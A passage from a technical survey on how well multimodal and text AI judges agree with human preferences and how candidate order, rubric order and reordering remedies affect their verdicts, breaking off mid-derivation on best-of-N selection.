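Some of that lead may not reflect better judgment. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the eight models that wrote the answers, so each judge's own answer appears in about half the sets. If people often ranked GPT-5's answers first, a judge that favoured them for any reason would score well.

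Accuracy also depended on the kind of question. All three judges did worst on ordinary questions about an image, at 80.0% for GPT-5, 62.5% for Claude and 61.3% for Gemini. On safety questions they reached 93.8%, 80.0% and 75.0%. Open general-purpose models scored 39% to 49% on the ordinary questions and 64% to 78% on the safety questions. This may be because a judge can often recognise an unsafe reply from its text, but has to look closely at an image to choose between two descriptions of it.

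On video, the judges perform almost equally. GPT-5 matched the human first choice on 50.1% of the 495 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 49.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49.1% and the newer Gemini 3 Flash on 52.3%. The margin of error is about four points either way, so the differences are too small to rank these judges reliably. A score of 50% corresponds to a rescaled accuracy of 0.33, which is well above guessing but far below the image results.

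Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that judging video answers remains difficult, but noise in the human ranking probably contributes too. People compared each pair of models about 551 times across 497 questions, so each pair of answers received only about one human vote. A single careless or idiosyncratic vote can therefore change which answer ranks first.

Best-of-four accuracy is also a demanding measure. Qwen3-VL-32B chose the right winner only 49.9% of the time, yet it put 77.8% of answer pairs in the right order. To find the best of four answers, a judge has to place it above the other three. If it gets each of those comparisons right 77.8% of the time and its errors are independent, it succeeds in 0.778³, or 47%, of cases. Rescaling the two figures to correct for guessing gives 0.33 for choosing the winner and 0.56 for ordering pairs. The gap remains because picking a single winner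 is harder than ordering a typical pair.

### Judging the figures in vision papers

In VisionQ, an October 2026 benchmark from Vu and colleagues, image judges compare the outputs of computer vision methods on one stated criterion. The researchers collected 3,911 comparisons from papers at three conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two annotators linked each comparison to the sentence in the paper that names a winner, and a third settled disagreements. Scoring uses 309 blind questions from 109 papers, though a few of the questions still mention a method by name.

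Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people most often of the 21 judges. It matched their choice 68.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% expected by chance, which gives a score of 0.54 on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.5 each matched about 63% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 58%, and the weakest judge, Grok-4.20, 39.8%. Gemini's lead over the next four judges is larger than sampling error would explain, but the order among those four is uncertain. Gemini matched people's choice 76% of the time when the criterion concerned an object's form, but only 52% when it concerned a relation between objects, such as whether a hand touches a cup. The 52% figure is rough because it is based on only 31 questions.

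These accuracies measure agreement with authors who were assessing their own work, so Vu and colleagues had two people with computer vision experience answer 126 of the questions without seeing the claims. The raters saw the options in a private order and could answer "cannot tell".

One rater almost always chose an image and agreed with the authors on 57.9% of the questions. The other answered "cannot tell" on 30.2% and agreed with the authors on 47.6% of all questions, or 68.2% of those where they chose an image. The two raters picked the same image on 62 questions, and that image was the authors' winner on 47 of them. A judge that always made the raters' shared choice would score only 76% on those 62 questions.

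The authors' answer key is still informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the authors on 80.9% of the 47 questions where both raters also did, and on 60.0% of the 60 where at least one rater picked another image. The other five judges in this comparison also agreed with the authors more often when both raters did. But on 10 of the 309 questions, no judge chose the authors' winner, and typically 17 of the 21 judges chose the same alternative. Six of those 10 questions were in the human study, and at least one rater agreed with the judges on four of them. The authors probably overstated their result in some of the cases that look like judge errors.

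Across all 126 questions, Gemini agreed with the authors 71.4% of the time, more often than either rater did. This does not make it a better judge, because the raters could abstain, and the model judges kept most of their accuracy without the criterion and often changed their choice when the options were reordered.

Missing information accounts for some of the remaining errors. Many criteria ask how faithfully an output matches an original picture, but the standard questions don't include that picture. When Vu and colleagues added it, accuracy on the affected questions rose by 9.8 points for GPT-5.3-codex and 4.9 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both raters also agreed with the authors more often after seeing the original.

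### Other recent comparisons with people

Multimodal RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, includes 1,000 pairs of images generated from text prompts. *RubricRM* (2026) tests current models on these pairs and on other text-to-image comparisons. Across these tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy ranges from 73.9% to 84.8%, compared with 67.8% to 77.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chance is 50%, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's rescaled accuracy is between 0.48 and 0.70, similar to the better results on sets of four.

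No judge leads on every benchmark. On the original Multimodal RewardBench, Yang and colleagues measured 82.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64.6% for GPT-5, the reverse of their order on MR²Bench images. GPT-5 also has two scores on VL-RewardBench, a set of difficult pairs that test general instructions, invented details and mathematics. Yang and colleagues report 75.0%, and *Lost in Translation* reports 81.7% for the English version. The first figure weights each category equally, which lowers it because GPT-5 does worst on a small category. The two papers also use different prompts.

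| Test | Judge | Accuracy | Chance level | Rescaled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLLM-as-a-Judge, pairs without ties | GPT-4V | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| VL-RewardBench, English pairs | GPT-5 | 81.7% | 50% | 0.63 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4% | 50% | 0.65 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, pairs | GPT-5 | 64.6% | 50% | 0.29 |
| MR²Bench images, best of four | GPT-5 | 87.1% | 25% | 0.83 |
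| MR²Bench images, best of four | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 25% | 0.62 |
| MR²Bench video, best of four | GPT-5 | 50.1% | 25% | 0.33 |
| VisionQ, two to four options | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.6% | 32.2% | 0.54 |

GPT-5's rescaled accuracy ranges from 0.29 to 0.83 depending on the test, so a judge's result on one benchmark is weak evidence of how it will do on a different kind of task.

A model judge can agree fairly well with people when it rates one output at a time. In *Uni-MMMU* (2025), a benchmark for models that produce both images and text, Cohen's kappa between the model judge and professional annotators was 0.72 for images and 0.74 for text. The judge agreed slightly more with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.75 for both. Two models may share mistakes, so agreement between them can't replace a check against people.

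Averages over many answers are easier to get right than individual verdicts. In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, Shih, Wu and Chen (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro score three models on 280 text, audio, video and image questions. For each input type, its average scores ranked the models in the same order as three human annotators' averages. Individual annotators did not always agree on that order, and one ranked Qwen-2.5 above Gemini 2.5 on audio.

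The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, was stricter than people only for some models, although Shih and colleagues describe it as slightly stricter. It scored Qwen-2.5 below the human average on all four types of input, but scored Gemini 2.5 above it on all four, by 0.54 points out of 5 on video. It may have favoured a model from its own family, or it may have exaggerated real differences in quality. These errors didn't change the order of the three models, because the gaps between them were mostly large, but they could easily have reversed the order of two closely matched models.

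### Prediction intervals for a judge's score

A judge's score of 4 out of 5 doesn't show how far a person's score might be from it. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction, a statistical method, to attach a range to each score. The method requires a set of answers that people have already scored, and it works with any judge whose probabilities for the possible scores are available.

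In its simplest form, conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin around each new prediction. Suppose people have scored 99 answers, and a program predicts each human score from the judge's output. The method sorts the 99 prediction errors from smallest to largest and uses the 90th as the margin. If that error is 1.5 points, an answer with a predicted score of 3.2 gets an interval from 1.7 to 4.7. The human score will fall inside such intervals at least 90% of the time on average, if the new answers resemble the ones used to set the margin. The guarantee does not apply to each kind of answer separately. In the main version that Kumar and colleagues used, the interval's width also varies with how the judge spreads its probability over the five scores.

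They applied it to 5,717 scored answers from the 2024 benchmark, using half to set the intervals and half to test them. Scores ranged from 1 to 5, so an interval could be at most 4 points wide. The average width was 2.85 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.05 for LLaVA-Critic-7B (a model trained to judge), and 3.13 for Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B. Intervals this wide exclude very few possible scores. The three judges gave the human's exact score on only 32% to 34% of answers and missed it by two points or more on 24% to 30%.

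The judges score bad answers too high and good answers too low. When a person gave an answer the lowest score, LLaVA-Critic's score was 1.73 points too high on average, Phi-4's 1.98 and Gemini's 0.89. When a person gave the top score, all three judges' scores were too low, by 0.74 to 1.04 points. A rule that rejects answers the judge scores below 2 would therefore let many bad ones through.

A judge's confidence predicted these errors poorly. Gemini put more than 99% of its probability on one score for 83% of the answers, but agreed with the human on only about a third of them. Its intervals were still the narrowest, because the small probabilities it gave the other scores were informative.

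### Tasks that widen the intervals

LLaVA-Critic's intervals were narrowest for answers about the aesthetics of images, at 2.08 points, and widest for infographics, at 3.50. They were 3.37 points wide for mathematics problems with diagrams and 3.08 for charts. The order of the tasks by interval width was nearly the same for all three judges. Kumar and colleagues sorted the tasks into three levels of difficulty and set the margins separately for each. This narrowed the easy group's intervals from 3.55 to 2.96 points and slightly widened the hard group's, from 3.63 to 3.78. These figures were calculated after moving the ends of each interval to whole scores.

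Charts had wide intervals but also the highest correlation between judge and human scores of all 14 tasks, at 0.507. On WIT, a set of Wikipedia images, the correlation was only 0.164 but the intervals were narrower, at 2.38. Kumar and colleagues call this a decoupling of ranking and scoring, and measure it with

gap = |correlation| - (1 - width / 4).

The term in brackets is 1 when the intervals have no width and 0 when they cover the whole scale. The gap is 0.507 - 0.23, or 0.28, for charts and 0.164 - 0.405, or -0.24, for WIT. A large positive gap is meant to identify tasks on which a judge orders answers better than it scores them. The researchers recommend comparing answers with one another on these tasks instead of relying on the judge's scores.

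The advice is sensible, but this experiment is weak evidence that the judges rank well. The correlation of 0.507 is modest, and a straight-line prediction based on it would reduce the typical spread of human scores by only 14%. Correlation and width also both tend to grow when the answers vary more in quality, and chart answers may more often be clearly right or clearly wrong. The correlation is also computed over answers to different questions, while an N-way judge has to order several answers to the same one. Studies that test comparisons directly provide stronger evidence for preferring them, but those studies do not always favour pairs over separate scores.

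The quality of the human scores also matters. Each answer in the 2024 benchmark has a score from one person. When Kumar and colleagues applied LLaVA-Critic to Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions with scores averaged over several people, the average width fell from 3.05 to 0.68 and the correlation rose from 0.402 to 0.906. They attribute this to better labels and a better-defined task, but both changed at once, so their separate effects are unknown. The choice of judge matters too, as Phi-4, twice the size of LLaVA-Critic, reached a correlation of only 0.128 on the same captions.

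### Open-ended requests and languages other than English

Judges agree with people least when a request is open-ended. On the translated versions of VL-RewardBench in *Lost in Translation*, GPT-5 chose the right answer on 87.7% of mathematics pairs and 83.6% of pairs that test for invented details, but on only 60.9% of general-instruction pairs, a rescaled accuracy of 0.22. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model in that study, scored 49.7% on general instructions, which is no better than guessing. People may also disagree with one another more about such requests, because their preferences depend more on taste.

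The study's main subject is language. It tests 22 judges on the same preferences in 25 languages, with Gemini 3 Pro translating both the questions and the answers. GPT-5 was almost unaffected. It scored 81.7% in English and 80.6% in Kazakh, which has the least training text of the languages in the set. Most other judges did worst in Kazakh:

| Judge | Average over 25 languages | English | Kazakh |
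|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.3% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.7% | 78.6% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.8% | 69.6% | 62.0% |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 58.8% | 62.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.0% | 50.2% | 40.1% |

Qwen3-VL-32B's rescaled score falls from 0.39 in English to 0.24 in Kazakh, so it loses more than a third of its advantage over guessing. An average over all languages hides this drop, because scores in most other languages are close to the English score. In Kazakh, Gemma-3-27B scores below the 50% expected from choosing randomly between two answers. A weak judge could fall below chance because the study counts unreadable replies as wrong, or because the pairs in VL-RewardBench are deliberately difficult.

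Imperfect translation probably causes part of the drop. Qwen3-VL-32B's average accuracy over all languages fell from 68.8% to 64.4% with one weaker translation model and to 58.1% with another, although the ranking of the Qwen judges did not change. The human preferences also come from the English originals, and native speakers did not compare the translated answers. A clumsy translation could lower the quality of the answer people preferred.

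The study also covers questions about charts in the same languages. It treats GPT-5's verdicts, rather than human ones, as correct and scores the open models on how often they match. In a check of 300 samples, at least two of three human experts agreed with GPT-5 93.5% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B matched GPT-5 on 70.9% of the English chart pairs and 64.7% of the Kazakh ones. Because GPT-5 judged the pairs in every language, one can't tell from these figures whether it misjudges charts in a particular language.

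## What happens when the same candidates are reordered

A language model has to receive the candidates in an N-way comparison in some order, but that order is unrelated to their quality, so a sound verdict would be the same in any order. Order does matter in some other tasks. When Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) audited 18 multimodal models in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, they had to drop 52 of the 70 questions in one multi-image test because the wording referred to images by their position.

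### How researchers test for order effects

The test for two candidates is to swap them, and for more than two, researchers often use every cyclic order. Four candidates appear as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, which takes four calls and puts each candidate in each position once. Most candidates keep the same neighbours, so this test can miss effects of what comes just before a candidate. Random permutations also vary the neighbours, but long lists have too many orders to test them all, so researchers usually sample a few.

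The program then has to translate each reply back into a candidate, because a judge that answers "B" in all four cyclic orders has picked four different candidates.

Testing more orders can raise the share of questions on which the verdict ever changes, but cannot lower it, so a rate from six orders is not comparable with one from two. Some verdicts change even without reordering. Vu and colleagues ran the small multimodal model Gemma-4-E4B on two types of graphics processor with identical input, and it gave different answers to 117 of 538 questions. A careful tester therefore repeats one order several times, measures how often the verdict changes, and subtracts that rate from the rate found with reordering.

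### A steady lean and plain instability

A judge with position bias favours a particular position, but a judge can also change its verdict when the order changes without favouring any position. Suppose three judges each see the same four candidates in every cyclic order.

| Order shown | Stable judge | Unstable judge | Judge that leans to the first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A (1st) | A (1st) | A (1st) |
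| B, C, D, A | A (4th) | C (2nd) | B (1st) |
| C, D, A, B | A (3rd) | A (3rd) | C (1st) |
| D, A, B, C | A (2nd) | C (4th) | D (1st) |

The stable judge and the unstable judge each pick every position exactly once, so a count of winning positions would show no position bias in either. Yet the unstable judge picks A half the time and C the other half.

In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of texts to three unnamed text-only models, 12 times in each order. On one dataset, a model favoured whichever text came first on 30.3% of pairs and whichever came second on 32.6%. These preferences almost cancelled out across the dataset, but the model gave the same verdict in all 24 runs on only 37.1% of pairs. Another model, on a different dataset, mostly favoured the first position, preferring the first text on 65.0%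 of pairs and the second on 3.7%.

Repeating the same order can't reveal either problem. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested text-only judges on pairs of answers. Of the 17 judges they ran several times, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent on identical input, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for self-agreement. Swapping the order of the two answers still changed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs in one benchmark and 36.7% in a harder one.

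### Measures for whole rankings

When a judge ranks all the candidates, each order produces a full list. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, start from the share of orders in which the judge places candidate i above candidate j:

q(i,j) = (number of orders with i above j) / (number of orders tested).

A judge that ignores order has a q of 0 or 1 for every pair. A q of 0.5 means that the order determines which candidate wins.

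Their first measure is pairwise instability. It divides the input positions into regions, such as start, middle and end, and computes q(i,j) separately for each combination of regions. The instability of a pair is the largest of these values minus the smallest. If A beats B in 90% of orders when A is near the start and B near the end, but in 40% when they trade places, the instability is at least 0.5. The final figure is the average over all pairs. With 20 orders and nine combinations of regions, each combination has only about two observations, so chance inflates the result. The average is therefore more useful for comparing methods than as an absolute amount.

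The second measure is the distance from the best single ranking, the one that contradicts the fewest verdicts. It is the average share of contradicting verdicts per pair:

distance = [sum of (1 - q(i,j)) over pairs where the ranking puts i above j] / (N(N-1)/2).

The third measure, mean tau, takes Kendall's tau between every two of the judge's rankings and averages the results.

Suppose the unstable judge in the table ranks the candidates A, B, C, D in two of the orders and C, A, B, D in the other two. Then q(A,C) and q(B,C) are both 0.5, and the verdicts on the other four pairs never change. Even the closest single ranking contradicts half the verdicts on each of the two unstable pairs, so the distance is (0.5 + 0.5) / 6, or 0.17. Of the six pairs of rankings, two are identical, with a tau of 1, and four have a tau of 0.33, so mean tau is 0.56. Both measures depend on the same values of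 q, so as a judge's rankings become less consistent, the distance usually rises and mean tau falls.

### Flat exposure with inconsistent rankings

Bito, Ren and He applied these measures to three small text-only models that ranked films or books for a user. They presented each list in 20 random orders and read each ranking from the probabilities the model gave to the candidates' labels. Identical input therefore always produced an identical ranking, so any change in the ranking came from the order of the candidates.

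A single pass was compared with three remedies for order sensitivity. One combines the rankings from three shuffled passes by awarding points for each place. Another, called SGS, takes the model's top candidate, removes it, shuffles the rest and repeats until none remain. The third, STELLA, first measures how the model's choices depend on position, then queries the model up to ten times per list and uses those measurements to correct each top choice for its position. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B on lists of 25 films, where a hit means that a film the user later chose is in the top five.

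| Method | Passes per list | Lists with a hit | Pairwise instability | Distance from best ranking | Mean tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1 | 55.6% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Three shuffled passes | 3 | 54.8% | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| STELLA | up to 10, plus calibration | 59.2% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| SGS | 25 | 56.3% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.83 |

With a single pass, films near the start of the input reached the top five less often than later ones. With STELLA, a film had about the same chance of reaching the top five wherever it appeared in the input. But STELLA produced almost unrelated rankings when given the same films in different orders. It had the most hits and the least consistent rankings for all three models, on both films and books.

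As with the unstable judge above, exposure can be balanced while individual rankings keep changing, because it is averaged over many lists. STELLA's updates also use only the model's top choice from each query, so it may have little evidence about the rest of a list of 25. The consistency measures cover every place in the ranking, so they do not show how often the top film changed. Reordering might affect a system that needs only one winner less than one would expect from a tau of 0.12.

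### How often multimodal judges change their choice

LLaVA is the most extreme multimodal case, copying the prompt's "ABCD" in 88.2% of its rankings in the 2024 benchmark. Recent judges' choices depend on the candidates' content, but also still on their order. Vu and colleagues tested six multimodal judges on all 309 VisionQ questions with the candidates in every cyclic order, using 1,029 composite images per judge.

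| Judge | Same crop in every order | Accuracy, original order | Mean accuracy over all orders | Accuracy of a vote over orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 20.4% | 45.6% | 44.4% | 36.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 41.1% | 53.7% | 54.1% | 47.6% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 44.3% | 58.6% | 59.8% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 51.1% | 61.2% | 60.9% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 51.5% | 56.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 70.9% | 69.2% | 67.6% |

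Random guessing would pick the same crop in every order on 13.8% of questions. The chance is 1/2 with two options, 1/9 with three and 1/64 with four, and the question set includes all three. Gemma-4-E4B is not far above guessing on this measure, and even Gemini changed its choice on more than a third of the questions.

This instability barely shows up in accuracy. Gemma-4-E4B's average accuracy over all orders is only 1.2 points below its accuracy in the original order, because it gains about as many right answers as it loses. Instability also doesn't match how strongly a judge favors the last option. The three Gemma judges, including the least stable one, chose the last option about as often as random guessing would, while Gemini, the most stable judge, chose it 36.3% of the time, against an expected 30.0%.

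Some of these changes may have little to do with order. In a separate test, Vu and colleagues mirrored every crop left to right and kept the order fixed. Gemini chose the same crop as before on 89.0% of questions, GPT-5.3-codex on 79.3% and Gemma-4-31B on 71.5%. Many verdicts seem close enough that almost any irrelevant change to the picture can alter them.

Vu and colleagues also tested, on a larger set of questions, whether judges follow the position or the letter. They moved all the crops along by one place but left the letters where they were. Gemma-4-E4B's answer stayed in the same place on 53.5% of questions and followed the crop on 36.8%. When they removed the letters from the image and named the options by position, the answer still stayed in the same place on 53.5% of questions, so the position itself seems to matter more than the letter.

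### Reordered questions in the 2026 audit

Paruchuri and colleagues tested multimodal models on multiple-choice questions, not on judging candidates. The results are still relevant because choosing among answer options closely resembles choosing among candidates. They gave each model every question with the options in six different orders, and counted a flip if any two of the model's answers differed.

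| What the researchers reordered | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT 5.5 | Average of 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options (text questions) | 11% | 13% | 9% | 36% |
| A set of images | 10% | 13% | 15% | 24% |
| Evidence mixing text and images | 25% | 26% | 24% | 50% |

Averaged over these and two kinds of text evidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 13.4%. Stronger models flipped less often. A model judge graded the answers to questions with mixed evidence, so some flips on those questions may come from the grading.

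The researchers repeated a single order six times with two Gemini models to see how many answer changes came from random variation. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 3% of questions about sets of medical images when the order stayed the same and on 10% when it varied. For the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 10% and 14%, so most of its changes on these questions were not clearly due to order.

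Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 29% of visual mathematics problems when the options were reordered, compared with 10% of general text questions. The mathematics problems may be harder, but the gap is still a reason not to use a text test to predict how a model will behave with images. In *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) also found that the order of the options and the order of the text and image both affected the answers of fourteen vision-language models.

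A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to these changes. Paruchuri and colleagues tested seven models on medical questions with text evidence and found that the flip rate exceeded the doubt each model expressed by 9 to 62 percentage points.

### Low pairwise bias in frontier text judges

Some recent text judges are very consistent when the two answers in a pair are swapped. Norman and colleagues measured the share of verdicts that changed after a swap on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, and on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. On MT-Bench, they also measured the lean towards one position, which is the distance between 50% and the first position's share of wins.

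| Text-only judge | Lean, MT-Bench | Flips, MT-Bench | Flips, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 points | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.4 points | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points | 12.2% | 21.9% |

Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same tiny lean, but Kimi changes its verdict more than twice as often when the candidates are reordered. The flip rate is also more trustworthy here. If a judge never declares a tie, its lean cannot exceed half its flip rate, yet three of the five judges in the table exceed that limit. Ties probably explain this, because they lower the first position's share of wins without showing a preference for the second.

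Flip rates seem to be higher for N-way choices about images. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on 3.5% of text pairs but on 35.3% of VisionQ questions. Having more options could explain some of the difference. The winner among four candidates has to beat three others, and if each of those comparisons had an independent 3.5% chance of flipping, the winner would change about 10% of the time. The rest could come from the use of images, from candidates being closer in quality or from testing more orders. Norman and colleagues also restricted the model's reasoning, while Vu and colleagues left it at the default setting. No experiment has separated these causes, and Norman and colleagues warn against applying their results to multimodal judging.

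Reordering probably changes a judge's verdict much more often when the candidates are close in quality. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 text judges on pairs and lists, and found that position bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the candidates and only weakly on their length. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest position lean of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues studied, at 0.2 points. But when Feng and colleagues gave it pairs of answers written by a single model, swapping the answers changed its verdict a quarter of the time. A test on answers from different models can therefore overstate how stable a judge will be in best-of-N selection, where the candidates come from one model.

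### The order of scores and criteria in a rubric

Scoring each candidate separately avoids the effects of candidate order, but the prompt may still contain other lists whose order could also matter, such as a scoring rubric. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open models as text-only judges with a rubric describing each score from 1 to 5. They rotated the lines of the rubric so that every score appeared equally often in each position. A judge unaffected by order would then choose the score in each position 20% of the time.

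On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last line 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first line, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference. Because the direction of the bias depends on the model, neither listing the best score first nor listing it last would be neutral for all of them. Finer scales did not reliably reduce the bias, and Gemma-3-27B's roughly doubled when the scale went from five points to nine.

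The order of the criteria had a separate effect. When a single prompt asked for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and fluency, moving a criterion to another place in the list shifted its average score by up to 0.80 points out of 5.

These shifts can change which candidate wins. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt by their average scores over ten rubric orders, and again by their scores with the usual order. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Ties probably account for some of these differences, since whole-number scores from a single order often tie and averages over ten orders seldom do. That would explain why even GPT-OSS-120B had almost no lean, yet its top answer also changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

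### Telling the judge to ignore the order

In tests by Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, the simplest remedy, an instruction to ignore the order of the rubric, left the judge's position bias at 99% of its original level. Giving the judge two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias to 66% of that level.

Multimodal judges can also favor a position despite being told not to. The prompt for the larger VisionQ question set includes "do not default to any particular position", but GPT-5.5 chose the last option on 53.9% of questions when it was correct on only 38.8%.

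Paruchuri and colleagues asked the model to rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this cut flips on medical text questions from 30% to 18%, but the rate on visual mathematics stayed at 29%. A larger reasoning allowance also lowered flips on the medical questions, from 41% with about 1,000 tokens to 28% with 24,000. The larger allowance made almost no difference on easier text questions.

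### Why voting lowered accuracy

Taking a vote over verdicts from several candidate orders, an obvious remedy for order effects, lowered accuracy on VisionQ for five of the six multimodal judges compared with a single call. Gemma-4-E4B lost 8.7 points and Gemma-4-26B lost 6.1. The other three declines, of 2.3 to 3.6 points, could be due to chance.

The main reason is that Vu and colleagues count ties as wrong. Suppose a judge answers 100 questions with two options. It picks the right option in both orders on 50 questions, picks the wrong one in both orders on 20, and changes its choice on the remaining 30. A single call is right on 65 questions on average, because it gets half of those 30 right. A vote across both orders ties on all 30, so it scores only 50. With four options, the unstable judge in the earlier example splits its votes two against two and also scores nothing, although half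 its individual choices may be right.

The loss is therefore largest for the judges whose answers change most when the candidates are reordered. Gemma-4-31B was the only judge to gain, by 4.2 points, but its mean accuracy over all orders was already 3.7 points above its accuracy in the original order, so the vote added only half a point.

Instead of treating a tie as an error, a working system could keep the first verdict, which with two options gives the same accuracy as a single call, or pass the case to a person. In question-answering tests with two Gemini models, Paruchuri and colleagues found that accuracy was 62.9% with one call and 64.8% with a majority vote over three. Accepting an answer only when two calls agreed also gave 64.8%, but left about a fifth of the questions unanswered. Six calls did no better than three, at 64.0%.

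### Spending extra calls only on hard cases

Vardasbi and colleagues have a model compare each pair of texts in both orders and stop if the verdicts agree. If the verdicts differ, they break the tie by repeating the comparison in both orders until one text has more votes.

This works because, for 94% to 99% of pairs, at least one of the two orders produced the same verdict every time. When the judge prefers A and also favours A's position, it picks A on every run. In the other order, the two preferences conflict and the verdict varies from run to run. A then needs to win only one of those runs to have the overall majority.

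The method matched the accuracy of a fixed 24 calls per pair with 81% fewer calls, averaging between 3.1 and 9.4 per pair. It works only if the judge's output is somewhat random, because a judge that always repeated its two conflicting verdicts would never break the tie. Vardasbi and colleagues tested it only on pairs of texts, but they suggest that cyclic orders could extend it to longer lists.

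When judges score each candidate separately with a rubric, averaging over a few rubric orders also gives most of the benefit. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that averaging over ten orders brought the text judges' scores closer to human ones. Three orders gave 70% of that improvement, and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%, so the improvement came mostly from varying the order.

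### Averaging probabilities and correcting the average lean

Taking a vote across orders ignores how close each verdict was. Suppose a judge gives X a probability of 55% and Y 45% in one order, but X 10% and Y 90% in the other. The vote is tied at one each. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities gives -1.45 for X and -0.45 for Y, so Y wins clearly.

Vu and colleagues reordered the candidates for Gemma-4-E4B on 538 test questions from the larger VisionQ set. Averaging the model's answer probabilities over every cyclic order raised accuracy by 9.7 points and took 2.8 calls per question. Voting over cyclic orders scored only 31.4%, far below a single call. Norman and colleagues note that most of the providers in their study do not expose the probabilities that averaging requires.

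Another method, PriDe, tries to correct position bias with only one call per new question. It uses other questions to estimate how much probability the judge gives each position regardless of content, then subtracts the logarithm of that estimate from the judge's log-probabilities on the new question. This added only 0.9 points, which could be chance. The estimated shares for four positions were 29%, 20%, 24% and 27%, so there was little average bias to remove. But the same judge usually kept choosing the same position when the crops were reordered. It seems to favour different positions on different questions, which a single correction for all questions cannot fix.

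### Training on every order

Vu and colleagues also trained Gemma-4-E4B as a judge, which they called VisionQ-Judge. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Both replies in a pair contained the same sentence of evidence and differed only in the letter of the chosen option, so training could not reward longer or more polished wording. Each of the 2,687 training questions appeared in every cyclic order, with the letters changed to match, so the winning crop appeared equally often in each position.

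| Remedy for Gemma-4-E4B | Calls per question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe | 1 | 47.0% | 48.0% |
| Averaging log-probabilities | 2.8 | 47.0% | 56.7% |
| Training without reordered copies | 1 | 50.4% | 52.4% |
| Training with one reordered copy | 1 | 50.4% | 57.7% |
| Training on every cyclic order | 1 | 50.4% | 61.0% |
| Training on every order, then averaging | 2.8 | 47.0% | 61.2% |

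The two starting accuracies differ because the tests ran on different processors, so the gains are more comparable than the final accuracies. Training on every order raised accuracy by 10.6 points, slightly more than averaging did, and the trained model needs only one call. Reordering appears to provide most of the benefit, since training without it raised accuracy by 2.0 points. However, the versions with more orders also had more training examples, which may explain part of the difference.

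Training improved accuracy most on questions whose right answer was not the last option, where the base model's lean toward the last option had hurt it. Accuracy on these questions rose from 40.7% to 54.9%, compared with a rise from 65.6% to 70.5% on the others. The trained judge also chose the same crop in every order on 50.2% of questions, up from 26.8%, but the order can still change the winner on the other half. Averaging over orders after training raised accuracy further, from 57.4% to 61.2% on the same processor, though a gain of that size could be chance.

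## What changes as the number of candidates grows

Adding candidates makes it more likely that at least one is good, but also that the judge badly overrates one of the others. A system that keeps the top-scoring candidate therefore selects partly for quality and partly for the judge's mistakes.

### Why the top score overstates the winner's quality

Suppose each candidate has a true quality q, and the judge gives it the score

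s = q + e,

where e is the judge's error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0. Quality has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of v.

The variances of independent quantities add, so scores have variance 1 + v. Let m_N be the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Scores spread sqrt(1 + v) times as widely as those draws, so the winner's expected score is m_N × sqrt(1 + v).

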